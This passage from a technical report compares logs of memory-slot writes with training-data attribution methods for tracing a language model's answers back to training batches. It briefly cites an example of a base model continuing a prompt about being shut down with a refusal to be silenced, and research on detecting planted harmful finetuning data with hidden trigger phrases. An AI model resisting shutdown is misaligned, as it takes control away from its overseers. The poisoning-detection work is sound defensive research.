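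Matching the two records without that premise could produce very long lists of batches. In the model that Lin and colleagues trained, a question and answer of 20 tokens make 20 × 128 = 2,560 lookups. Each batch in the document run changed 1% of the table. If reads and writes fell on slots at random, every batch would have changed about 26 of the slots read, and the match would return all 1,824 batches. In the trivia run, it would return about 72% of the 1,000 batches. The real lists are probably shorter, because the selection rule avoids slots that the model reads for most texts, but nobody has measured them.

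The closest published example of such a match comes from a different kind of memory layer. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, Zhao and Jones (2026) of Sakana AI built small language models that keep writing to tables of 262,144 slots while they read a text. In one test, they hid five codes, each paired with a six-digit number, in a text of about 4,000 tokens, had the model read it four times, and then asked for one of the numbers. For each digit of the answer, they listed the 16 slots that the model read (eight in each of two layers) and the passage it had been reading when it last wrote to each slot.

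Over the whole answer, most of these slots contained the right digit from the right passage, but for the first digit only 7 of the 16 did. The others held parts of other codes or scraps of unrelated sentences, and one slot that the model read for the fifth digit was empty. The model still got all six digits right. Zhao and Jones attribute this to agreement among the slots, but they did not test that explanation by removing any. Their trace also records only the last write to each slot, although some content from earlier writes may remain.

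### When a match proves little

A model can read a slot and barely use it. In Zhao and Jones's design, a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 mixes what the table returns with a vector that the layer computes without it:

$$\text{output} = g \times \text{retrieved} + (1 - g) \times \text{computed}$$

When they added the tables to models with full attention, which can already look back over the whole text, the gate values clustered near zero. These models still read eight slots per table for every token, so a read record would list those slots as used even when the gate was near zero. A useful record therefore needs the slot numbers, the weight of each slot and the value of the gate. The hook that Goyal and colleagues use to count reads is not enough because it doesn't record the weights or the gate value.

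A slot with a large weight at the lookup may still not affect the answer, because later layers may not use what was read from it. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) tested this in models that reason about images using special slots, which are positions in the input sequence rather than rows of a table. Replacing the slots' contents with zeros, random noise or a fixed vector changed accuracy by at most 0.027 across six settings, but changing the markers at the slots' boundaries had a strong effect. The slots seemed to hold visual information, but the models relied mostly on the markers.

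A slot with many writers raises another problem. In the document run, a match would list up to 18 batches for the average slot and treat them all equally. Some may have changed the slot a hundred times more than others, and two may have cancelled each other out. The log can do better if it contains the size of each change. Under plain gradient descent, a slot's value is its starting value plus the sum of all the changes to it, so the result of a lookup splits exactly into one part per batch:

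$$y = \sum_i s_i v_i^{(0)} + \sum_b c_b, \qquad c_b = \sum_i s_i\,\Delta_i^{(b)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the weight of slot $i$, $v_i^{(0)}$ is its value before logging began, and $\Delta_i^{(b)}$ is the change that batch $b$ made to that value. The split works because the weights for a given text never change. It also holds after the gate in Lin and colleagues' memory layer, because the gate multiplies $y$ by numbers that depend only on the token's vector.

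Suppose the model reads slot 2 with a weight of 0.4 and slot 5 with a weight of 0.6 to produce an answer. After step 3 of the example, these slots hold 0.4 and 0.5, so the lookup returns 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.46. Batch A contributed 0.16 through slot 2 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 through slot 5, for a total of 0.34. Batch B contributed the remaining 0.12. In Lin and colleagues' model, ten more layers follow the memory layer, and they are nonlinear, so a batch that contributes most of $y$ may have little effect on the answer.

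The model may also have known the answer before the batch arrived. Results in Lin and colleagues' appendix give a rough idea of how common this is. When they trained the two rival methods with plain gradient descent at very low learning rates, seven different settings all gave an F1 score of 0.36 on the 1,000 trivia questions, and scores on the other tests did not change either. These runs probably changed the model very little, so 0.36 is roughly its score before it saw the facts. The memory model's starting score was even higher. For many of the 1,000 facts, the log would therefore contain a batch that taught the fact, and the answer would read slots that the batch had changed, but the model would have answered correctly without the batch. The log doesn't record what the model learned in pretraining, so a reader who looks only at the logged batches will tend to overestimate their effect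 on the answer.

### How many slots carry one fact

Lin and colleagues also looked at how widely a fact is spread. They collected the slots that every training paraphrase read and that the model also read when it answered the question. They call this the core set. It typically contained 100 to 500 slots. For the three questions they examined in detail, it was larger than the 25 or 100 slots that they had to train:

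| Question | Core set | Trained slots needed |
|---|---|---|
| How long was the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban? | 477 | 25 |
| What was the cat in *Rising Damp* called? | 169 | 25 |
| Who was the first US-born winner of golf's British Open? | 193 | 100 |

The 25 trained slots are not necessarily part of the core set. The selection rule picks them from the paraphrases without using the question, and Lin and colleagues found only that the two groups generally aligned, often at the ends of names. The core set probably overstates how many slots hold the fact, because Lin and colleagues did not filter out slots that the model reads for almost any text. Their main comparison of settings did not go below 25 slots, so fewer might have been enough.

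These figures suggest that testing slots one by one would be a poor way to explain an answer. If a fact is spread over 25 slots, removing one may hardly change the answer, and a reader could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. The batch is a better unit to test, because the model learned the fact from a batch, and a log can identify every slot that batch changed.

### Putting the old values back

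With stored old values, a reader can test the missing premise directly. The procedure would be:

1. Run the question and the recorded answer through the model as it was when it answered, and save the slots read and their weights.
2. Look up the batches that had changed those slots by then.
3. Rank the batches by the length of their contribution $c_b$.
4. Take one batch's changes out of the slots, leave the rest of the table alone, and run the same text again.
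5. Compare the log probability of the recorded answer before and after, then repeat for the next batch.

The log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. It is more informative than checking whether the answer changes. If a batch raised the probability of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.95, removing the batch would leave the answer unchanged but lower its log probability by 0.46. It also matters that the recorded answer stays fixed, because if the model wrote a new answer each time, it would read different slots for the later words, and the comparison would mix two effects.

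When several batches have written to a slot, restoring the value from before batch A would also undo every later write. The reader instead has to subtract A's change from the slot's current value. That change is the old value in the log entry for the next write to the slot, minus the old value in A's entry. If there was no later write, the current value replaces the next entry's old value. The subtraction may introduce small rounding errors. A log that lists only slot numbers can show which batches might have affected an answer, but it cannot be used to test whether they did. Explaining answers therefore requires the much larger log with old values.

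In Lin and colleagues' model, only the part from the memory layer upward needs to run again. For a 40-token text, testing all 1,824 batches of the document run means processing about 73,000 tokens, which takes little computation for a model of this size. The ranking step is needed only for much longer logs or answers.

Similar tests are already standard in research on dense models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) tests four models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. It runs each model on a corrupted question, restores one component's internal values to what they were with the intact question, and measures how much this helps the model recall the fact. This method can locate the layer or module that matters for a fact but not the training data behind it, which subtracting a logged change could identify.

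*Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?* (2026), an audit of memory in video models, is even closer to the procedure above. At one memory read, it swaps only the content the model receives and keeps the query, the selected locations and everything downstream the same. It compares performance with the correct content, with substitutes and with no content. The audit allows for the possibility that memory helps regardless of its content, for example by improving the model's current representation in a general way. For this reason, setting a slot to zero would be a bad test of batch A, because the slot may have been useful since pretraining and the test would attribute that usefulness to A.

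### Where the test misleads

Two batches that taught the same fact can hide each other. Suppose the model in the six-slot example gives its answer whenever the lookup returns more than 0.1. With different changes left in the table, the result would be:

| Changes left in the table | Lookup result | Model gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.46 | Yes |
| A only | 0.34 | Yes |
| B only | 0.12 | Yes |
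| Neither | 0 | No |

Removing batch A or batch B alone doesn't change the answer, but removing both does. A reader who tests one batch at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

This would happen often in practice. The Michigan group made three passes through its exam questions, so each question appeared in three separate updates. Wikipedia articles also repeat facts from one paragraph to the next. Log probabilities make the problem less severe than in the table, because even a redundant batch usually raises the model's confidence somewhat, but they would still understate each batch's effect.

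One remedy is to use the provenance record to group batches that share a source, then remove each group together. Another is to remove all logged changes, then put one batch's changes back and see whether the answer returns. In the example, this test would show that A alone or B alone was enough to produce the answer. Removing pairs of batches would also work, but 1,824 batches form about 1.7 million pairs, so the reader would have to choose which ones to try.

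The test also doesn't show what would have happened if the model had never seen a batch. Without A, slot 5 would have been at 0 when B arrived, and B would have moved it halfway to 0.7, to 0.35. Subtracting A's change from the final table leaves only 0.2. The test therefore measures how much the answer depends on what A left in the table, but not how A affected later writes. Influence functions are meant to estimate the full effect of leaving out a training example, using gradients. In models with several memory layers, a change in a lower layer can alter the reads above it. The test still validly measures the effect on the whole model, but $y$ no longer splits into one part per batch.

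### A test on an additive store

In *Kathleen Remembers*, Fountzoulas (2026) ran a test of this kind on a much simpler memory. His model, Kathleen, predicts text one byte at a time without attention. He added a store called the notebook, which has about 25,000 trainable parameters. Each write turns a piece of text into a vector of 2,048 numbers and adds it to a single running total, so the notebook has no slots. A fixed code based on the preceding seven bytes later retrieves what followed them. Because the store is a sum, subtracting a fact's vectors removes that fact.

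The test text was random filler words with five planted facts, each pairing a key with a six-byte value. At the end, the model received one key and had to produce its value. For each byte it produced, Fountzoulas removed each fact in turn, measured how far the byte's score fell, and took the fact with the largest drop as the source. This method identified the correct fact for every byte the model got right, both in 512-byte texts and in 2,048-byte texts, which were four times as long as any the model had trained on. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. He also found that about 95% or more of the correct bytes depended on the notebook, meaning the rest of the model would not have produced them alone.

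Removing a fact permanently worked as well:

| | Texts of 512 bytes | Texts of 2,048 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy on the removed fact | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Accuracy on the four other facts | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy on the removed fact, notebook alone | 3.5% | 2.6% |

Chance was 3.8%, so the removed fact was gone, and the others were intact. The figures for the notebook alone show that the information had left the store and that the rest of the model was not just overriding it.

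This is the best evidence so far that removing one write at a time can identify the source of an output. But the test was about as easy as it could be. It used only five facts, which each appeared once and did not overlap, so one source could not mask the effect of removing another. The perfect score covers only correct bytes, and the model got almost a fifth of the bytes wrong. The method has not been tested on wrong answers, whose source is often what a reviewer wants to know.

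The effect of removing a fact is also easier to trace in the notebook than in a memory layer. The notebook feeds directly into the final scores, so the drop in a byte's score is exactly what the removed fact had added. Each write depends only on the text, so removing one does not affect later writes. In a table trained with gradients, by contrast, batch B's change to slot 5 depended on what batch A had left there, and ten layers stood between the lookup and the answer.

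The Kathleen models in the study have between 0.2 and 3.4 million parameters, at most about 1/400 of the size of Lin and colleagues' model. When Fountzoulas attached the notebook to a model that predicts whole words, it added little, he says because the next word rarely has one exact answer. Most language models work with tokens that are closer to words than to bytes. Fountzoulas is the study's sole author and has filed a provisional patent application on the mechanism.

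### What a log of reads and outcomes can determine

Removing changes and rerunning the model is an experiment. It takes less computation to collect many read records, note which answers were right, and use statistics to estimate how much each slot contributes. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) shows that this method can fail however much data there is. The paper studies AI agents that keep a store of text memories, retrieve a few for each question, and then succeed or fail. It defines a memory's value as its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the amount the memory adds to the chance of success, averaged over all orders in which the memories could be added.

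Behnam's main theorem says that if the agent retrieves the same number of memories every time, the log cannot determine the value of any of them. In the simplest case, the chance of success is a baseline plus the values of the retrieved memories:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Here $r$ is the outcome, $S$ the set of retrieved memories, $\theta_0$ the baseline chance of success with no memories, and $\theta_i$ the value of memory $i$. If $S$ always contains $k$ memories, adding any amount $a$ to every value and subtracting $ka$ from the baseline leaves every prediction the same. Suppose an agent always retrieves two of its four memories and succeeds 80% of the time with each pair. Each memory could be worth 0.3 with a baseline of 0.2, or nothing with a baseline of 0.8. More episodes of the same kind could never distinguish these two cases, although they do show that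 the four memories are equally valuable. Adding one episode with a single memory and one with three would make all four values identifiable, apart from noise.

Other patterns of memory use can also keep a log from determining each memory's value. If two memories always appear together, the log can determine at most their combined value. If a question has memories that no other question uses and the agent answers it once, the log can determine the value of at most one of them. Behnam checked 14 standard benchmarks for agent memory in 55 configurations and found that their logs did not determine any memory's value. Ordinary statistical software would still return a number for each memory, without a warning.

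Behnam's method, LEDGER, reports a memory's value with a confidence interval only when the log determines that value, and it merges memories that always appear together. It also varies how many memories the agent retrieves and reserves 40% of each set for relevant memories that the agent has seldom retrieved. On HotpotQA benchmark questions with one shared store, these retrieval changes raised the share of memories with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. On LoCoMo, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Behnam could test the intervals only on synthetic data, where he knew the true values. On real logs, the values describe an association, because the question affects both which memories the agent retrieves and how likely it is to succeed.

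The theorem partly applies to memory slots. Each head in Lin and colleagues' model reads exactly 32 slots for every token, so the theorem covers logs of single lookups. Recording weights instead of reads doesn't help, because each head's weights add up to one, so a change in the baseline can still be offset by a change in the values. The theorem does not strictly apply to whole answers, which differ in length and in how many distinct slots they read. But a log of a thousand answers can determine at most a thousand values, and the table has a million slots. Repeating a question would add nothing, because the reads would be identical.

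The theorem is about logs of what happened to be retrieved. It does not limit the put-back test, because anyone with the model and the stored old values can choose which changes to remove. Behnam notes that random removals avoid the problem because the sets vary in size and do not nest inside one another. A reader of a write log could remove a random half of the candidate batches, measure the log probability of the answer, repeat this many times, and estimate each batch's contribution. This would also help with duplicates. In the earlier table, A and B would each get half the credit for the answer, whereas removing them one at a time gave them none. For 1,824 candidate batches, the method needs at least 1,825 runs, and more if the batches interact strongly.

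## Logged writes and training-data attribution compared

The put-back test can't show how the model would answer if it had never trained on a batch. Researchers have spent years estimating this for dense models, in a field called training-data attribution. Their methods need no slots and often no log, but recent tests show that their estimates are often poor.

### What leaving an example out would change

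The exact quantity is the leave-one-out effect. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, define it in terms of the loss on a test text $x$:

$$\delta_x(z) = F_x(S) - F_x(S \setminus \{z\})$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $z$ is one example in it, and $F_x(A)$ is the loss on $x$ after training on the set $A$. An effect of −0.2 means that including $z$ in training lowered the loss on $x$ by 0.2.

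In the six-slot example, slot 5 would end at 0.35 if A had never arrived. The lookup with weights of 0.4 on slot 2 and 0.6 on slot 5 would then return 0.21 instead of 0.46, a drop of 0.25. Subtracting A's logged changes from the finished table gives a drop of 0.34, which overstates A's effect here because B would have made up part of the difference.

Finding the exact effect of a training example on a real model requires retraining the model without it, once for each example. Training is also partly random, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models, and the effect of one text among millions can disappear in that noise. Most methods therefore estimate the effect from gradients.

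### Influence functions

Influence functions go back to Frank Hampel's work on robust statistics in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The formula is short:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, x) = g_x^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

The vector $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, taken at the finished weights. It gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse converts the push into a movement of the weights. The weights move little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data holds them in place, and far in flat directions. The query gradient $g_x$ then converts the movement into a change in the loss on the test text. A positive score means that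 the example helped.

A model with a single parameter θ shows how the estimate works. Training minimizes the average of ½(θ − value)² over the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, which sets θ to their mean, 3. The gradient for the value 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the Hessian is 1. Dividing the gradient by the Hessian and by the number of examples, 4, predicts that leaving out the 6 would change θ by −0.75. The actual change is −1, since the mean of the other three values is 2. With thousands of values, the predicted and actual changes would almost agree. But the formula relies on the loss being bowl-shaped and on training having reached its minimum, and large networks meet neither condition.

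The Hessian of a billion-weight model would have a billion times a billion entries. Most current methods replace it with $G^\top G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is the matrix of all the training gradients and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. They also multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it, and store only the short versions. Longer versions give better estimates but take more space, and reading them from disk soon takes up nearly all the query time. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) profiled an earlier method of this kind, LoGRA, on a small model and found that reading stored gradients took 96% of the query time.

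LoRIF reduces this cost in two places. It stores each shortened gradient, which has the form of a matrix, as the product of two thin matrices, and it keeps only the strongest directions of the Hessian. The space this frees allows it to use longer gradients. Li and colleagues tried the method on Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and the 3.8 million examples that its developers used for finetuning:

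| Method | Stored gradients | Preparation | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 1,815 GiB | 180 hours | 1,088 s | 0.18% |
| LoRIF, smaller index | 334 GiB | 186 hours | 223 s | 0.26% |
| LoRIF, larger index | 1,335 GiB | 200 hours | 844 s | 0.39% |

The tail-patch score is a substitute for retraining, which would take far too much computation at this size. It measures how much the probability of a query's answer rises after the finished model is trained for one more step on the 48 highest-ranked examples for that query. A good score shows that training on the retrieved examples makes the answer more likely, but the model might have given the same answer if it had never been trained on them. Li and colleagues also cut every example to 512 tokens and did not attempt to cover the pretraining data, which is much larger.

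### Following the training run

Influence functions look only at the finished model. Trajectory methods also use the path that training took. The best-known one is TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020. It saves checkpoints during training and sums the products of two gradients over them:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, x) = \sum_c \eta_c\, \nabla\ell(\theta_c, x)^\top\, \nabla\ell(\theta_c, z)$$

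Here $\theta_c$ are the weights at checkpoint $c$ and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate. The product is positive when a training step on $z$ would also have lowered the loss on $x$ at that checkpoint.

TracIn leaves out what later training did to the change. Satoshi Hara and colleagues had included this in 2019. For an example used at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, their method estimates the effect as

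$$\eta_s\, \nabla\ell(\theta_T, x)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla\ell(\theta_s, z)$$

Each factor in the square brackets shows how one later step passes on, shrinks or redirects the change. In the six-slot example, A raised slot 5 by 0.3. B's step had a learning rate of 0.5 and a Hessian of 1, so its factor is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and 0.15 of A's change survives. Subtracting 0.15 from the final 0.5 gives 0.35, which is what slot 5 would have held without A. The estimate is exact here only because the loss is quadratic. For a neural network it is approximate, and its errors add up over the steps.

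In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured those errors. They removed one example from one update, reran the rest of training as recorded, and compared the true change in the loss with each method's estimate. They scored each method with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

The largest correctable error came from the optimizer. Existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but the models were trained with AdamW, the same optimizer that lets masked memory slots move. A version that follows AdamW's momentum and scaling raised the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

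In further tests on two small image classifiers, the estimates were almost perfect when only a few training steps followed the removed example, but they also became less accurate as that number grew. This matters for any model that keeps learning, because a reviewer may ask about batches that are thousands of updates old.

These methods also depend on a log. To match the actual run, Deng and colleagues replay the recorded batches, their order and the learning-rate schedule. A team that keeps a provenance record for memory slots would already have all three.

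### How accurate the estimates are

The standard test of training-data attribution is to retrain the model on random subsets of its training data. Li and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training set of GPT2-small, a 124-million-parameter model, and trained five models from scratch on each half. For each test text, they added up the attribution scores of the examples in each half and checked whether models trained on the halves with higher totals predicted the text better. The rank correlation between these totals and prediction quality is the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

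| Method | LDS | Stored data | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, influence functions on the full gradients | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.14 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |
| Gradient products without the Hessian | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 s |
| Similarity of the model's final internal vectors | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 s |

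A correlation of 0.34 means that the scores account for about 12% of the variation in the ranking. Some of the rest is random variation between training runs, which no method could predict. Li and colleagues also ran the direct test on a task with only 1,024 examples. They removed 50 examples one at a time, retraining with 50 random seeds, and LoRIF's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects.

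Scores for pretraining data are lower still. Dagli and colleagues trained four models with between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters and tested attribution against 256 subsets of the data. Their method, STRIDE, avoids weight gradients by training small corrections to a model's output, each of which imitates the effect of extra training on a random subset. It records how each correction changes the prediction for a query, then searches for a small set of examples that would explain those changes. STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.18, higher than every other method tested. It took 9.9 hours on the largest model, compared with an extrapolated 52 hours for LoGRA, which could not finish.

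Even the best score therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation. One of the examples shows how hard such results are to judge. Given the opening words "When humans try to shut me down, I will", the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 continued with a refusal to be silenced. STRIDE ranked advice to federal contractors about government shutdowns as the most influential text. This ranking could be correct, because a base model only continues text and the words overlap, or it could be an error. Only retraining without the document could settle which.

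### Repeated facts and lookalike texts

Many attribution estimates fail when training data contains repetition, as real data does. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, finetuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. Since no other text contains these facts, the source documents for each one are known. The test measures what share of those documents a method ranks at the top.

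TRAK, a method that uses shortened gradients, recovered about 90% with one document per fact but less than 10% with 50 differently worded documents per fact. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. When Yu and colleagues then added distractors, documents that copy the question's format but describe another function, TRAK dropped to almost zero. BM25, an ordinary keyword search, did well throughout because the invented names occurred in both the question and the right documents.

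They traced much of the failure to the loss function. The usual cross-entropy gradient is a more informative gradient multiplied by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Once the model has learned a fact, $p$ is close to 1, so little gradient remains for the tokens it learned the fact from (only 1% at $p$ = 0.99). Averaging over the whole document then dilutes what is left with gradients from unimportant words. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and distractors, plain gradient products found 1% of the right documents. Removing the factor $1 - p$ and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 100%.

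On an external benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy on the related facts fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the corrected loss. Token selection mattered much less on this benchmark. Their invented-fact tests covered only one-token answers, and in practice nobody knows in advance how many tokens to count.

A write log should avoid the fading gradient because it stores each change as it happens, before the model knows the fact. That may not be enough, since TracIn, which is designed to use checkpoints from during training, also recovered less than 35% of the documents in the function task. Lookalike texts would probably produce false matches in a log as well. The key lookup depends on wording, so a distractor in the format of the question would read, and perhaps change, many of the slots that the question reads.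 The log would then list it beside the documents that taught the fact. The put-back test should separate them, because removing a distractor's changes would have little effect on the probability of the right answer.

Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on 35 finetuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal vectors, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Rankings from the gradient family had almost no correlation with those from the text-embedding family. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family,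 compared with 50% for guessing.

They did not test which rankings were correct. Disagreement need not mean that one family is wrong, since each may detect a different kind of connection. When Dagli and colleagues planted copied problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, in a finetuning set, LoGRA flagged 62% of the copies. Accepting documents that either LoGRA or STRIDE flagged raised this to 74%, though a combined list also contains more candidates. Having several methods is a risk in disputes that rely on attribution because, as Schoenegger and Roth warn, someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

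### Logging a dense model

The developer of a dense model could also log every update, and an exact log would help restore earlier versions. But each entry would list nearly every weight, so matching an answer to the log would return all the batches. Even in the reinforcement-learning runs where Jiang and colleagues found that rounding left about 99% of the stored numbers unchanged, every answer used the 1% that changed.

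Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, describe the same problem in gradients, where the effect of one example is spread thinly over a huge number of weights. They mixed a small number of harmful examples into the finetuning data of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and ranked the data by influence on harmful answers. Of the ten examples that classical influence functions ranked highest, on average at most 3.5% were planted. Their own method compares the model's internal vectors and the gradients of those vectors at a single layer, and at least 99% of its top ten were planted. Weight gradients can still work despite the spreading. LESS, which also uses them, reached between 90% and 98%, but only 6% to 24% when the planted data contained a hidden trigger phrase.

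Dense models can even have a finer record than the write log described so far. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present software that captures each example's gradient during ordinary training without changes to the training program. They benchmarked it on models with up to 110 billion parameters. A weight matrix's gradient is a sum over tokens, and each token's term is the product of two vectors, so the software can store the vectors instead of the full gradient. This preserves the gradient exactly and takes less space when the text is short.

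The gradient of a slot's value is also a sum over tokens, so a memory log could separate the texts within a batch in the same way. For each token, the logger would save the slots read, their weights and the gradient at the layer's output. For one of Lin and colleagues' trivia batches, with 4,096 tokens, this would take about 21 MB, ten times as much as saving the old values of the 500 changed slots. Under plain gradient descent, the log would show exactly how much each text contributed to each change. The extra detail would only be worth storing for batches with mixed sources, unlike these, which held paraphrases of one fact.

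### Item by item

| | Write log for memory slots | Attribution in dense weights |
|---|---|---|
| What someone records | The rows each batch changed, when, and by how much | Nothing for influence functions; checkpoints, batch order and learning rates for trajectory methods |
| What someone estimates | The effect of a batch's changes on an answer | The effect of leaving out an example |
| Work during training | Copying the changed rows at each step | None, unless the method needs checkpoints or gradients |
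| Work before the first question | None | 186 hours on two GPUs for the 70B model |
| Work per question | A lookup, and one partial rerun for each batch tested | About 0.2 seconds when 1,000 questions run together |
| Smallest unit | A batch, or a text or token with extra logging | An example or token |
| After more training | Entries remain correct, but reads stay the same only if the keys and lower layers stay fixed | A gradient index needs rebuilding, and trajectory estimates become less accurate |
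| If nobody logged anything | No answer | Possible if the weights and training data still exist |

A write log doesn't necessarily take less storage than a gradient index. LoRIF's smaller index for the 70B model takes about 94 KB per example, while the old values for one paragraph in Lin and colleagues' document run take 41 MB, over 400 times as much. A bare list of changed slots would need only 40 KB per paragraph. The old values could be used to undo an update, but nobody could restore a model from shortened gradients. A team that only wants to rank sources by influence, and never to undo an update, may need less storage with the gradient index.

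The last row of the table also applies to models with memory layers. The values in a memory layer are ordinary trainable numbers, so gradient methods work on them. A team that loses its log or starts it late can still estimate which texts mattered, with the same weaknesses as for any other model.

### Do sparse writes make attribution exact?

A write log can identify with certainty which rows changed, provided the logger compares rows before and after each step. The log doesn't explain why the model gave an answer, since the model may have known the answer already, and later batches might have taught it even if the logged batch had been missing.

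Sparse writes can also hide a source completely, because a batch reads many more slots than it changes. Suppose batch A changes a slot that batch B later reads but does not change. A's change affects B's predictions and therefore its gradients, so B writes different amounts into its own slots. The answer to a question that reads only B's slots then depends on A, although none of those slots has a log entry for A. The factors for later steps in the trajectory formula account for this effect. It can be computed from the batches and settings in the log, but a list of changed rows does not show it directly. Lin and colleagues did not measure the effect. It may be small, since generic text also reads most of the slots that a batch reads but leaves unchanged, and other batches rarely change those.

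Sparse writes do make the arithmetic much simpler. A 20-token question and answer reads at most 2,560 slots, so at most 2.6 million of the table's billion numbers have a non-zero gradient for that text. A trivia batch changed 500 slots, or about half a million numbers. The product of the two gradients involves only the slots they share, so there is no need to shorten the gradients with random matrices, which would introduce errors. If the text and the batch share no slots, the product is exactly zero.

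### A proposal: shortlist with the log, then rank

This suggests using both tools together, though the procedure described here is a proposal, not an established method. A reviewer would first use the log to list the batches that changed any slot the model read to produce the answer. A gradient method would then rank those batches, using only the shared slots and Hara's correction for later steps. Finally, the reviewer would run the put-back test on the top-ranked batches.

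The shortlist would be useful only for a long log. Without it, the put-back test for a 40-token text would process 40 million tokens per question if the log held a million batches. The savings would depend on how often batches share slots, which is unknown. If reads and writes were spread at random, as in the earlier estimate for the document run, every batch would be on the shortlist and the log would not reduce the processing.

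Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a preliminary filter from the same family as the final ranking method, because filters from other families discard documents that the final method would have ranked highly. The slot filter meets this condition for plain gradient products, since every batch it removes would have scored exactly zero. It does not meet the condition when the correction for later steps is applied, because it would remove batches that have only an indirect effect, which can have a non-zero score without sharing a slot with the answer.

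The proposal could be tested with invented facts, as in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. A researcher would teach a memory-layer model such facts, vary how many batches repeat each one, add lookalike texts, and compare the shortlist with keyword search and with a gradient method that ranks every batch. To measure what the filter loses, the researcher would take a random sample of the removed batches, replay the run without each one, and check whether the answer's log probability changes. Subset retraining, with five runs on each of 100 random halves of the batches, would take about 250 times the computation of the original run. That is too much for pretraining, but it may be feasible for a run of 1,000 sparse updates to a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

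## Using the log to review updates

When a reviewer traces a wrong answer to one batch, the log entry gives a step number, a time and a list of slots. To find out why the model learned something false, the reviewer also needs the texts in the batch and the documents they came from. A review can instead start with a withdrawn document, so the records have to link slots to batches and batches to sources, and be searchable in both directions.

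### Where the path breaks

Lin and colleagues' model trained only on paraphrases and synthetic versions of its sources, and such rewriting can introduce errors. Suppose a paragraph gives a pressure limit of 6 bar and some of its rewrites give 8. A reviewer who had only the original could not explain the error, and one who had only the rewrites would probably blame the original. The provenance record therefore has to contain the original as it read on the day of the update, each rewrite, and the name, version and prompt of the model that wrote it. A reviewer who finds one bad rewrite can then look up everything else that model produced.

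Lin and colleagues suggest that a model could learn a preference from a single user's message. A service with many users would probably combine messages to save computation, and then one log entry would cover up to 64 people. The selection rule ranks slots by their reads across the whole batch, so if one user's message reads a slot heavily enough to get it selected, every other message that reads the slot can change it too. The counter that Goyal and colleagues attach to the value table adds up reads per batch, so it can't show which text caused them.

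Saving the reads and gradients of every token would separate the users' contributions but take much more space. The simplest solution is to keep one source per batch, as Lin and colleagues did, but this requires more update steps. They also mention choosing slots for each text instead of each batch as future work. Each text would then have its own list of slots, though the lists could overlap.

### Keeping the source through dataset processing

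The link between a document and its source is often lost before training starts. A typical pipeline cleans the documents, tokenizes them and packs the tokens into one long file that no longer shows who wrote what. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents software that preserves this information.

The pipeline calls OriginBlame once for each record it writes. OriginBlame identifies the record by a hash of its content and stores the hash with links to the source file and its authors. When the pipeline packs documents into a token file, OriginBlame saves each document's token count, in order. Adding up these counts gives the position where each document starts, so users can trace any stretch of the file to an author. Users can look up a line's authors or all of an author's lines.

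OriginBlame does not track training steps or slots, but a write log could store the fingerprint of each text in a batch. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, a batch of 64 texts would need about 2 KB, and the whole document run would need less than 4 MB.

Xue tested the software on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia. Tracking slowed processing by 1.3% to 4.0% in one common framework and by 2.1% to 19.0% in another, and it increased storage by 23% to 33%. On source code from the Linux kernel, the slowdown in the second framework reached 41%, because the files are small and quick to process, so tracking is a larger share of the work. Looking up all of an author's records took less than a tenth of a second.

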